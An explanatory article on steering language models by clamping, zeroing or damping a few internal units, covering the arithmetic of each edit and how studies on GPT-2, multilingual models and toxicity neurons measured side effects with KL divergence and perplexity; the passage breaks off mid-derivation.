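# Side effects of steering language models by intervening on a few internal units

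## What it means to edit a few units, and what counts as a side effect

Steering by internal intervention changes what a language model writes by altering a few of the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing its trained parameters. A researcher picks internal quantities that seem tied to a behaviour, such as a topic, a tone or a language, then holds them at chosen values or adds something to them as the model continues. Prompting and retraining can serve the same ends, but editing a few numbers is attractive partly because it takes little compute and partly because it looks precise. If only a few dozen numbers out of several hundred thousand change, the rest of the model's behaviour ought to stay the same. Whether it does depends on what the edit does inside the model, and testing this requires defining which behaviours count as the rest.

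### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability that the following token is "the" is 0.77.

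The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. In the textbook's example, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. An edit that shifts one next-token distribution therefore shifts the probability of every text that passes through that point.

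### The units

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. For each token in the context, the model keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its initial value and the outputs of the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to 1.

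Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of heads that run in parallel, and each head copies information from the residual stream of some tokens into that of another. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write the activation of neuron $j$ as

$$a_j = f(w_j \cdot \hat{x})$$

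where $\hat{x}$ is the residual stream after normalisation (rescaling to a standard size), $w_j$ is the neuron's input weights and $f$ is a fixed non-linear function. The layer then adds $a_j v_j$ to the residual stream. The vector $v_j$, which they call the neuron's output vector, is the same for every input; only the amount $a_j$ varies. The smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a residual stream of 768 numbers and 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, so about 37,000 neurons. Attention heads follow the same pattern, except that one head's output is a small group of numbers, often 64 or 128, each with an output vector of its own.

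An internal unit is a single number inside the model that a researcher can read and change. It can be a neuron's activation, one coordinate of a layer's output, one of the numbers in a head's output, or the strength of a learned feature. A learned feature is a direction in the activations that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has found. Researchers went looking for learned features because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, surveyed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions of different features overlap. The plainest reason to expect side effects is that if a neuron helps represent three concepts, forcing it on to promote one also affects the other two.

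### Four kinds of edit and their arithmetic

Clamping sets a unit to a fixed value whatever the input. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Damping multiplies the unit's activation by a factor between 0 and 1. Additive steering adds a fixed multiple of some direction to the residual stream instead of editing individual units. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) does this at one layer, on the last token of the prompt.

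The first three reduce to one line of arithmetic. Neuron $j$ contributes $a_j v_j$, so replacing $a_j$ with a new value $a_j'$ changes the residual stream at that token by

$$\Delta x = (a_j' - a_j)\, v_j$$

| Edit | New value | Added to the residual stream | Added where the neuron was silent ($a=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | $0$ | $-a\,v$ | nothing |
| Ablation to the average $\bar{a}$ | $\bar{a}$ | $(\bar{a}-a)\,v$ | $\bar{a}\,v$ |
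| Damping by a factor $\lambda$ | $\lambda a$ | $-(1-\lambda)\,a\,v$ | nothing |
| Clamping to $c$ | $c$ | $(c-a)\,v$ | $c\,v$ |
| Additive steering, strength $s$, direction $d$ | none set | $s\,d$ | $s\,d$ |

If a neuron's activations over four tokens are 0, 0, 3 and 0, zeroing it subtracts $3v$ at the third token, where $v$ is the neuron's output vector, and has no direct effect at the others. Clamping it to 3 leaves the third token unchanged and adds $3v$ at the other three. For a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand, zeroing edits only that token, while clamping it to its value there edits the other 999. On text unrelated to the target concept, clamping is in effect additive steering along $v$, so there is no reason to expect forcing a neuron on to be as contained as switching it off.

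In most models, a neuron described as "silent" seldom has an activation of exactly zero. Older networks used ReLU, which turns every negative input into an exact zero, but GPT-2 uses the smoother GELU, and many newer models use SiLU. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) gives the formulas as $x\,\Phi(x)$ for GELU, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $x\,\sigma(x)$ for SiLU, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At an input of −1, they equal about −0.16 and −0.27, so setting such a neuron to zero adds a small positive multiple of its output vector. According to *Prox* (2026), the feed-forward layers in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral multiply a SiLU term by a second projection of the input, and the product can take either sign.

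Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) observe in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that modern language models have many near-zero activations but no strictly zero ones. One exception is Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a squared ReLU. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of its feed-forward activations are exactly zero. In models without exact zeros, zeroing a neuron has a small effect at almost every token and a large effect at a few.

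### From a changed vector to changed probabilities

The push's effect on the output is easiest to see when nothing lies between the edited layer and the output. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, show that adding $a_j v_j$ multiplies the unnormalised probability of each token $w$ by $\exp(a_j\, e_w \cdot v_j)$, where $e_w$ is the stored vector for $w$. Changing the activation from $a_j$ to $a_j'$ therefore multiplies that probability by $\exp((a_j' - a_j)\, e_w \cdot v_j)$. If the dot product for some token is 0.1 and a clamp raises the activation by 3, the factor is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. Each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has a dot product with $v_j$, so even a one-neuron edit generally reweights the whole vocabulary.

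Geva and colleagues sampled 120 output vectors from GPT-2 and had graduate students look for patterns in the 30 tokens that each vector promoted most. The students could match 37% of those tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. Geva and colleagues think 37% is an underestimate because the task is hard for people. Even so, a neuron that promotes tokens with a recognizable theme may also promote many that do not fit it.

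In a real model, there are usually layers between the edit and the output, and they alter the edit's effect. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note for interpretability researchers, explains that an edit at one layer also changes every later feed-forward and attention output in non-linear ways, so the final vector is not the old one plus the added direction. Attention heads also carry the change to later tokens.

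Edits can also cause side effects less obviously, through normalisation. In Knittel and Pfister's decomposition, the input to a later neuron is the sum of all upstream contributions, divided by the standard deviation of the residual stream. A large edit changes that standard deviation, which rescales every other contribution, including those unrelated to the concept.

The same paper also gives the best argument that the effects of an edit stay contained. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, Knittel and Pfister found that most dot products between a neuron's input weights and the output vectors of earlier layers are close to zero. When they replaced all but a small subset of a neuron's upstream inputs with their averages, its activation hardly changed. So a modest edit should strongly affect only a few downstream neurons. The argument weakens as the edit grows, because the shared divisor also starts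 to change. It doesn't predict how large the side effect will be, so one still has to measure the output.

### The distribution that should stay put

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, give the hope of precision a formal shape. They write the probability of a text $x$ given a concept $c$ as

$$p(x \mid y=c) \propto p(y=c \mid x)\; p(x)$$

The first factor measures how strongly the text shows the concept. The second, $p(x)$, is the unconditional output distribution, which is the probabilities the model gives to texts when nothing in the prompt asks for the concept. Steering should raise the first without changing the second. Suau and colleagues clamp $k$ neurons to their average activation on sentences that contain the concept, and they argue that $p(x)$ "should be minimally affected" because $k$ is tiny compared with the total number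 of units.

This argument is weak because the total number of units isn't used to calculate an edit's effect. The effect depends on how far each activation moves, how long the unit's output vector is, and what the later layers do with the result. The claim is better treated as a prediction that measurement can confirm or refute.

A side effect is therefore any change in the output distribution beyond the intended one. Researchers cannot compute $p(x)$ for every text, since there are infinitely many, so they test the model on a sample. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, zeroed single coordinates of layer outputs in GPT-2 and three other models and compared predictions before and after; for GPT-2 they used 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, compared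 predictions along answers that the unedited model had written. For edits that rewrite a stored fact in the weights, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) uses prompts about neighbouring facts. Each sample omits some kinds of text, so an edit that doesn't affect predictions on encyclopaedia prose may still damage code or dialogue.

### KL divergence and perplexity

The usual measure of how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

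$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is also asymmetric, so its value depends on which model is $P$. Suppose an edit raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, and the only other possible token falls from 0.999 to 0.9. The divergence is 0.10 nats with the unedited model as $P$ and 0.37 nats with the edited model as $P$. Timkey and van Schijndel use the unedited model as $P$, as do Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. This choice gives little weight to outputs that the edited model has newly begun to produce.

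For whole texts the divergence breaks up into steps. The probability of a text is a product, so the logarithm of a ratio of two such products is a sum of logarithms, one per token. Averaging over texts from the unedited model gives the identity that *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives for texts of fixed length:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P} \sum_t D\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

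Small disturbances add up over many tokens. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, so a text of that length from the unedited model is typically about 150 times less probable under the edited one.

The histories $x_{<t}$ in this formula come from the unedited model. An average over Wikipedia uses histories that people wrote, so it measures disturbance on ordinary prose rather than the whole-text divergence. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows how to estimate the whole-text divergence from samples. Averaging the log-ratio of whole-text probabilities is correct on average but noisy, and can even give a negative number. Sampling only the histories and computing the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each step is never noisier than this.

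Many steering papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, but it doesn't compare the edited model with the unedited one.

An edit can change a model's predictions without changing its perplexity. Suppose the next token is equally likely to be A or B, and an edit changes the model's probabilities for them from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6). The average negative log-probability is $-\tfrac12 \ln 0.6 - \tfrac12 \ln 0.4 = 0.714$ in both cases, so perplexity stays at 2.04. But the favoured token switches from A to B, and the KL divergence is $0.6 \ln 1.5 + 0.4 \ln \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.081$ nats. An edit to (0.5, 0.5) would improve perplexity to 2.00, with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats.

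An average score can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied models with weights compressed to fewer bits. Accuracy on seven tasks moved by 2% at most, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong, with the flips in the two directions nearly cancelling. They note that perplexity can hide changes in the same way, since lower probabilities on some tokens offset higher ones on others. Compression differs from editing a few neurons, but the cancellation comes from averaging, so it would affect either.

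### What else changed, and compared with what?

Measuring an edit's side effects requires a distance, such as KL divergence, between the output distributions of the original and edited models on text where the target concept should not appear. On text that calls for the concept, this distance would combine the intended change with the side effects.

A control intervention matters because almost any disturbance to a model changes something. Making an edit of the same size to random or unrelated units shows how much of the change comes from disturbance alone. For instance, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed attention heads in order of a score for how much information they carry only jointly with other heads, and compared this with five runs in random order. Removing heads in the scored order changed the output distribution more. Without the random runs, the growing divergence would have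 shown only that removing heads from a model changes it.

Two edits that change the same number of units can still differ in size. Zeroing ten neurons that are active on a text subtracts ten sizeable vectors from the residual stream, while zeroing ten random ones may subtract almost nothing, because most activations are near zero. A fair control therefore matches the length of the vector that the edit adds to the residual stream. Otherwise, a researcher can mistake the effect of a larger edit for evidence that a concept is more important.

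## Forcing a few concept-detecting neurons in GPT-2

The claim that clamping a tiny share of units barely changes $p(x)$ comes from experiments on two versions of GPT-2, with 345 million and 774 million parameters. Suau and colleagues tried to make these models write about a chosen concept, such as birds or football, without retraining them. Their method finds units that respond when the concept appears in the input, then holds those units at a high value while the model generates text. In some cases, three units were enough to steer the output.

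### Finding the units and setting the clamp

Suau and colleagues defined each concept using at least 100 sentences that contain it and a larger number that do not, up to 1,000 of each. The sentences came from OneSec, a collection of Wikipedia sentences that each have one keyword labeled with its dictionary sense. "Lead" the metal and a "lead" in a race are therefore separate concepts.

The method runs every sentence through the model and records the highest value each unit reaches over the sentence's tokens. It then scores each unit as a detector by its average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve. To compute this, it sorts the sentences by recorded value, highest first. At each sentence that contains the concept, it takes the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain the concept, and it averages these shares. If two of five sentences contain the concept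 and they rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1. The best unit for "smoke" scored 0.9999, while the best for one sense of "work" scored only 0.85.

These units include more than feed-forward neurons. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, an earlier paper on the same technique, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) read values from four places in each layer, two in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part. That makes 414,720 units in the larger GPT-2, of which 184,320 are feed-forward neurons in the usual sense. The feed-forward neurons were the best detectors, picking up about 3.5 times as many concepts as the next best group.

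To steer, the method takes the $k$ units with the highest average precision and clamps each one to

$$c_m = \frac{1}{N^+} \sum_{i=1}^{N^+} \max_t z_{m,i,t}$$

where $z_{m,i,t}$ is the value of unit $m$ at token $t$ of sentence $i$, and the sum runs over the $N^+$ sentences that contain the concept. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, describe this value as the unit's "mean maximum activation" in the presence of the concept. It is an average of peaks, and the clamp applies it at every token. Suppose a unit reaches 3 on the word "sparrow" and stays at 0 on the other 19 tokens of a sentence. Its average over the sentence is 0.15, but the clamp holds it at 3 throughout, so the total push is 20 times what a real sentence about sparrows produces. Suau and colleagues say that the clamp simulates the presence of the concept in the input. If so, it simulates an input more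 saturated with the concept than any sentence they used to find the units.

A high score also doesn't mean that a unit responds only to one concept. Average precision depends on the sentences without the concept, which are drawn at random from sentences about other keywords. A neuron that responds to birds and also to some rare kind of text could score close to 1 if the draw included none of that text.

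Related concepts are a more common problem. In the 2020 paper, Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each concept in RoBERTa-large, another transformer, and measured how much these sets overlap. For "chair" and "table", the number of shared units divided by the number in at least one of the two sets was 0.458, so about 63% of each concept's top units also belong to the other's. A clamp meant for chairs could therefore easily promote tables as well, though steering uses far fewer than 1% of units, and the overlap may be smaller among the best detectors.

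### The product-of-experts argument

Suau and colleagues read the factorisation $p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$ as a product of experts, Geoffrey Hinton's idea of multiplying distributions so that a text is probable only if every factor is high. Earlier steering methods supplied the concept factor, $p(c \mid x)$, from outside the model, with a separate classifier or a list of words. Suau and colleagues propose that GPT-2 already contains this factor in its concept-detecting units. If so, clamping more units would strengthen $p(c \mid x)$, though Suau and colleagues expect that clamping a large enough number, $k$, would eventually degrade $p(x)$.

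The factorisation is Bayes' rule. It holds for every language model and every concept, so it can't show that some of a model's units compute one factor and the rest compute the other. All of GPT-2's units contribute to a single next-token distribution.

The "few units among many" argument has another flaw. Forcing just 15 of the smaller model's 221,184 units can bring in the concept, so the small number of units doesn't show that the rest of the output is undisturbed.

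### Birds, work and pronouns

Samples from the larger model give a rough idea of how many more units it takes to damage the text than to steer it. The prompt is "Once upon a time" and the concept is birds. With 40 units clamped, the text is about treasure and a horse. With 60, it describes an invasion of house sparrows. With 80, it describes "our own ancestors" riding on "chicken-like air wings". With 200, only 0.048% of the model's 414,720 units, the text breaks down into repetitions of the word "bird". Each of these is a single sample, so the exact thresholds mean little.

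With 40 units forced for the sense of "work" that has weak detectors, the model wrote ungrammatical text unrelated to work, and with 100 it mostly repeated the word "work". With 60 units forced for "smoke", "gold" or "retirement", which all have detectors scoring above 0.99, it wrote readable sentences that mention the concept. Detector quality therefore seems to matter more than the number of units forced, but Suau and colleagues chose these samples to illustrate success and failure and did not test the pattern statistically.

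The main quantitative test concerns gender. Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 templates to get 1,037 prompts such as "The nurse said that". For each prompt, they clamped an increasing number of units for the concept "woman" or "man" in the smaller GPT-2 and generated 100 continuations at each step. They looked for the parity point, where the model is as likely to write "she" or "her" as "he" or "his". The median parity point was 15.3 units for "woman" and 3.9 for "man".

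They compared the quality of their text at parity with that of text from two other methods. FUDGE uses a separately trained network to predict whether a topic will come up later in the text, and adjusts the next-token probabilities accordingly. PPLM-BoW shifts the model's internal vectors at each step to make words from a list more likely. Both methods used a one-word list, "woman" or "man". The perplexities below are medians over the prompts, computed with the original GPT, GPT-2's predecessor.

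| Method | Perplexity at parity, "woman" | Perplexity at parity, "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 |

At parity, the clamped model wrote "woman" and "man" about as often as the unedited model did, while FUDGE produced them with a probability above 0.9. This is the study's best evidence that the clamp's effects are contained, because it changed the pronouns without filling the text with the concept word. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FUDGE, which was instructed only to produce that word, and Suau and colleagues expect that a richer word list would help it.

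Perplexity is weaker evidence. It measures how predictable the generated text is to another model, and a model can score well after losing nearly everything else it could write. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) compared several methods of training GPT-2 to write very positive text. In the most extreme case, all 10,000 samples from one method were the same fluent sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and perplexity would not have revealed the problem. The clamped GPT-2 lost far less variety, but only a comparison with the unedited model's distribution could show how much. Suau and colleagues also drew every token from the ten most probable ones, so their samples could not show how clamping affected the rest of the vocabulary.

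A single edit would not bring every prompt to parity, because the number of units needed varies a lot. For "woman", the middle 80% of prompts need 1 to 19 units, and prompts about warriors, priests and footballers are among those that need more than 20. Clamping 15 units, the median, would push about half the prompts past parity and leave the other half short of it. The number of units needed correlates with the model's initial bias for that occupation ($r = -0.81$ for "woman" and 0.65 for "man"), and Suau and colleagues suggest using this to choose $k$ automatically, which would mean a different edit for each occupation.

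For "The nurse said that", Suau and colleagues clamped the top 30 units for "man", then the next 30, and so on down the ranking. As a control, they also clamped ten random sets of 30. They did the same with "woman" for "The doctor said that". In both cases, the top 30 gave the highest probability of the target pronoun. This supports using the ranking to find units that affect the concept, but it gives little evidence about side effects because the only outcome measured was the pronoun. Also, although each set had 30 units, the sets may have added vectors of different lengths to the residual stream.

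None of these experiments compared the clamped model's predictions on neutral text with those of the unedited model, so the study did not directly test its claim that $p(x)$ stays almost the same.

### How much change does the concept itself require?

A clamp that works makes the concept common in the model's unconditional output, because the clamp is on for every prompt, including an empty one. The statement therefore can't be literally true. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted the method to languages and measured this effect. They generated 100 samples from XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, giving it only a start-of-text marker. Clamping 1,000 German-detecting units raised the share of samples in German from 0% to 89%.

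A more useful version of the claim is that the clamped model should behave like $p(x \mid c)$. This is the distribution one would get by generating a huge number of texts with the unedited model and keeping only those that contain the concept. For any two texts $x$ and $x'$,

$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x' \mid c)} = \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c \mid x')} \cdot \frac{p(x)}{p(x')}$$

If both texts are equally about birds, $p(c \mid x) = p(c \mid x')$ and their relative odds stay the same. An edit violates this if it shifts the odds toward ungrammatical bird texts or toward bird texts that mention horses. An edit can make nests and feathers more common without violating this, as long as they become no more common than they are in the unedited model's bird texts.

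The distance from $p(x)$ to this ideal is easy to calculate. Bayes' rule gives $p(x \mid c)/p(x) = p(c \mid x)/p(c)$. Taking the logarithm and averaging over texts from $p(x \mid c)$,

$$D\big(p(x \mid c) \,\|\, p(x)\big) = \ln\frac{1}{p(c)} + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid c)}\big[\ln p(c \mid x)\big]$$

Since $p(c \mid x)$ is at most 1, its logarithm is never positive, so the divergence is at most $\ln(1/p(c))$. It equals this bound when every text either clearly contains the concept or clearly doesn't. For a concept in 1% of texts, the bound is 4.6 nats per text, or an average of 0.046 nats per token for 100-token texts.

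Khalifa and colleagues counted how often particular words appear in GPT-2's output. The last column shows how much the output must change for the word to appear in every text.

| Word | Share of GPT-2's texts that contain it | $\ln 1/p(c)$, nats per text |
|---|---|---|
| US | 0.7% | 5.0 |
| amazing | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| Paris | 0.05% | 7.6 |
| amusing | 0.006% | 9.7 |

Rare concepts cost more, but the cost grows slowly: making a concept ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats per text.

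The same paper also provides the way to separate this cost from side effects. Of all the distributions in which every text has the concept, $p(x \mid c)$ is the one with the lowest divergence from the original model. For any other such distribution $q$, including that of a clamped model, the total splits into two parts:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c)\big) + \ln\frac{1}{p(c)}$$

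The term $\ln 1/p(c)$ is the smallest divergence that forcing the concept can produce, and $D(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c))$ is the side effect. To estimate the side effect, one would generate texts with the clamped model, score them under both models, average the log-ratio of the two probabilities and subtract $\ln 1/p(c)$. For a concept with $p(c) = 0.01$, if the total were 30 nats per text, the side effect would be 25.4 nats.

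The edited model's distribution has to come first in the divergence, whereas both Timkey and van Schijndel and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues put the unedited model's first. In their order, the divergence from the ideal would be infinite, because the unedited model generates texts without the concept and the ideal never does.

Steering often aims to make a concept more common without putting it in every text. Khalifa and colleagues cover this case as well. If a feature is present in a share $f$ of texts and the goal is a share $g$, the lowest possible divergence is

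$$g \ln\frac{g}{f} + (1-g)\ln\frac{1-g}{1-f}$$

Gender parity is a goal of this kind. In one experiment by Suau and colleagues, a GPT-2 model that writes biographies made 7.4% of them about women. Raising this to 50% requires a divergence of at least 0.65 nats per biography, much less than is needed to put a rare word into every text. Kojima and colleagues report that clamping the top 1,000 language neurons for Japanese raised the share of Japanese texts from 7% to 92%. If these samples reflect the true shares, the minimum is 2.2 nats per text. Neither group measured the divergence, so it is unknown how far the clamped models exceeded these minimums.

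There is one respect in which a constant clamp can't match the ideal, however well someone chooses the units. Applied token by token, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{p(c \mid x_{\le t})}{p(c \mid x_{<t})}$$

Suppose the concept is that the text contains the word "Paris". Before the word appears, the fraction on the right is greater than 1 for tokens that make it more likely. After it appears, $p(c \mid x_{<t})$ and $p(c \mid x_{\le t})$ are both 1, so the ideal model writes exactly as the unedited one would. The clamp holds its units at the same values however many times the concept has appeared, so they can no longer detect it. This probably contributes to the "bird bird bird" text, though forcing 200 units to their peak values may be enough to explain it.

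### Choosing units that work together

Suau and colleagues say that picking the top $k$ units one at a time implicitly treats them as independent, and that choosing them jointly might condition the model better. Their control experiment gives some support for this. The probability of the target pronoun fell as they moved down the ranking, but it rose again for units 121–150 with "man" and 91–120 with "woman", so some useful units score poorly as detectors. They also report that setting the top units to zero doesn't remove a concept, which also suggests that detecting a concept differs from producing it.

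Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, choose units by their joint effect on the output. In their example of why this matters, part of a network makes two copies of a number $x$ and multiplies them, so the output is $x^2$. One edit adds 1 to $x$ before the copying, and another adds 1 to one of the copies. At $x = 1$, the first edit alone raises the output by 3, and the second alone raises it by 1. Together they raise it by 5, because the output becomes $3 \times 2 = 6$. This is 1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and ranking the edits separately misses that difference. Transformers contain many such products, particularly in attention.

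Real units behaved the same way. In Llama 3.2 (3B), Ernst and colleagues tested the 16 units that a linear estimate predicted would most help the model translate English words into French. Pushing on some made the correct answer less likely. Pushing on others helped up to a point, and for pairs of units, the best result came from pushing on each by a different amount.

Their method, DSI, works on the outputs of attention heads, with each number counted as one neuron. The models have between about 70,000 and 147,000 of these. The steps are:

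1. Average each neuron's activation on prompts with ten solved examples of a task, do the same on prompts with none, and take the difference. This sets the scale of the push.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each push would help the model give the correct answer, and start with the $n$ most promising neurons.
3. Apply the pushes, estimate the effects again with them in place, and revise both the set of neurons and the strength for each one. Repeat for up to 50 steps, never using more than $n$ neurons, and restart from several different points.

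The result is a fixed amount to add to each neuron. Unlike a clamp, this leaves the neuron free to vary with the input.

Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks with prompts that contain no examples or instructions. In one task, for example, the prompt is just a country's name and the right answer is its capital. Six tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt, and six require picking a word out of the prompt. The table below shows the average accuracies with 64 neurons. The middle column uses the initial choice from step 2, with the same strength for all the neurons.

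| Model and type of task | No edit | 64 neurons, no refinement | 64 neurons, DSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), answer not in prompt | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 (8B), answer not in prompt | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 (4B), answer not in prompt | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), answer in prompt | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 (8B), answer in prompt | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 (4B), answer in prompt | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

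The improvement doesn't seem to come from stronger edits, since Ernst and colleagues summed the absolute strengths of the edits and found that the refined ones were not generally larger. This is encouraging for limiting side effects, because better-chosen units should produce the same intended change with weaker edits. In Qwen 3, 64 neurons are 0.043% of the total, close to the share at which the bird text collapsed.

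But accuracy here means only that the first token of the answer is correct. A more demanding test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must follow ordinary instructions while including a given concept in its answers. Ernst and colleagues steered two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each, and added the pushes at every token except the start marker. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction, and fluency. A zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. Editing 1,024 neurons did about as well as recent methods that change the whole vector, and editing 64 matched simpler whole-vector baselines.

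The ratings for instruction-following and fluency would reveal a collapse like the one with "bird", but they don't measure how the edit affects text where the concept isn't wanted, because every rated answer was supposed to include it. Ernst and colleagues suggest that targeting specific components may avoid "global shifts with potentially entangled downstream effects", but they didn't test this on neutral text either.

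Ernst and colleagues found that DSI often picks the same neurons for different concepts. They compared the sets of 256 neurons it chose for each of 150 concepts that the larger Gemma model expressed successfully. The concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to food and religion, yet 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. On average, then, at least a quarter of each set consists of neurons that DSI also picked for most of the other concepts. The researchers think these neurons support computations needed to express any concept in text. If so, an edit for one concept also affects computations that the model uses to express many others.

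## Silencing and damping neurons linked to toxic text

Switching off a neuron that is inactive on most text should disturb a model less than forcing it on, but the GPT-2 clamping study gave no figures for switching neurons off. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau and colleagues ranked neurons by how well they detected toxic language, switched off or damped the best detectors in models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters, and measured the effects on both toxicity and general performance.

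### Scoring the neurons

Suau and colleagues computed the scores from 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments in Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. As in the clamping study, they took each neuron's peak value in each comment, measured before the non-linear function. They count every output of the linear layers outside attention as a neuron. These include the usual feed-forward neurons and each coordinate of the vector that the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. Llama-2 and Mistral multiply the outputs of two projections to get each activation, and the outputs of each projection count as separate neurons.

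A neuron's score is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that the neuron's peak value is higher on a randomly chosen toxic comment than on a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Suppose a neuron peaks at 4 and 2 on two toxic comments and at 3, 1 and 0 on three non-toxic ones. The toxic comment has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A neuron that carries no information about toxicity has an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever the proportion of toxic comments, whereas its average precision, the score used in the clamping study, varies with that proportion.

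### Zeroing the best detectors

The simplest edit sets the $k$ highest-scoring neurons to zero on every input. To measure its effect on toxicity, Suau and colleagues generated 25 short continuations of each of 5,000 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. The toxicity score is the probability that a classifier flags at least one of the 25 as toxic.

On MPT-7B, an open model from 2023, zeroing 2,000 neurons lowered this toxicity score from 0.333 to 0.290 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 5.98 to 6.04. Zeroing more than about 2,000 raised both perplexity and toxicity, so the useful range ended at 0.3% of the model's 655,178 neurons. Clamping broke GPT-2's text about birds at a far smaller share, 0.048%. The models and measures differ, but the gap fits the expectation that silencing neurons disrupts a model less than clamping them.

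### Damping by a constant

Constant damping uses the same factor $\alpha$ for every selected neuron. On MPT-7B, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best. With a well-chosen number of neurons, damping cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Zeroing cut toxicity by a factor of only 1.1.

As a control, Suau and colleagues damped random sets of neurons in five runs. Perplexity rose, but toxicity hardly changed. The drop in toxicity therefore depends on the choice of neurons, while some of the rise in perplexity comes from disturbing the model at all. It's unclear how much, because the random edits may not have matched the targeted ones in size.

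Damping probably does less harm than zeroing partly because it is a smaller edit, since halving an activation changes the residual stream half as much as removing it. Another reason, which Suau and colleagues conjecture but didn't test, may be that a damped neuron still varies with the context, so later layers keep receiving a signal they can use, whereas a zeroed neuron provides none. One test would be to hold each neuron at its average, which removes the signal but keeps the usual level. If the conjecture is right, that should do about as much damage as zeroing.

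KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing changes, so for small edits it grows with the square of the edit's size, which also favours damping. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, derive this for multiplied activations. For a single neuron,

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2} F (1-\alpha)^2$$

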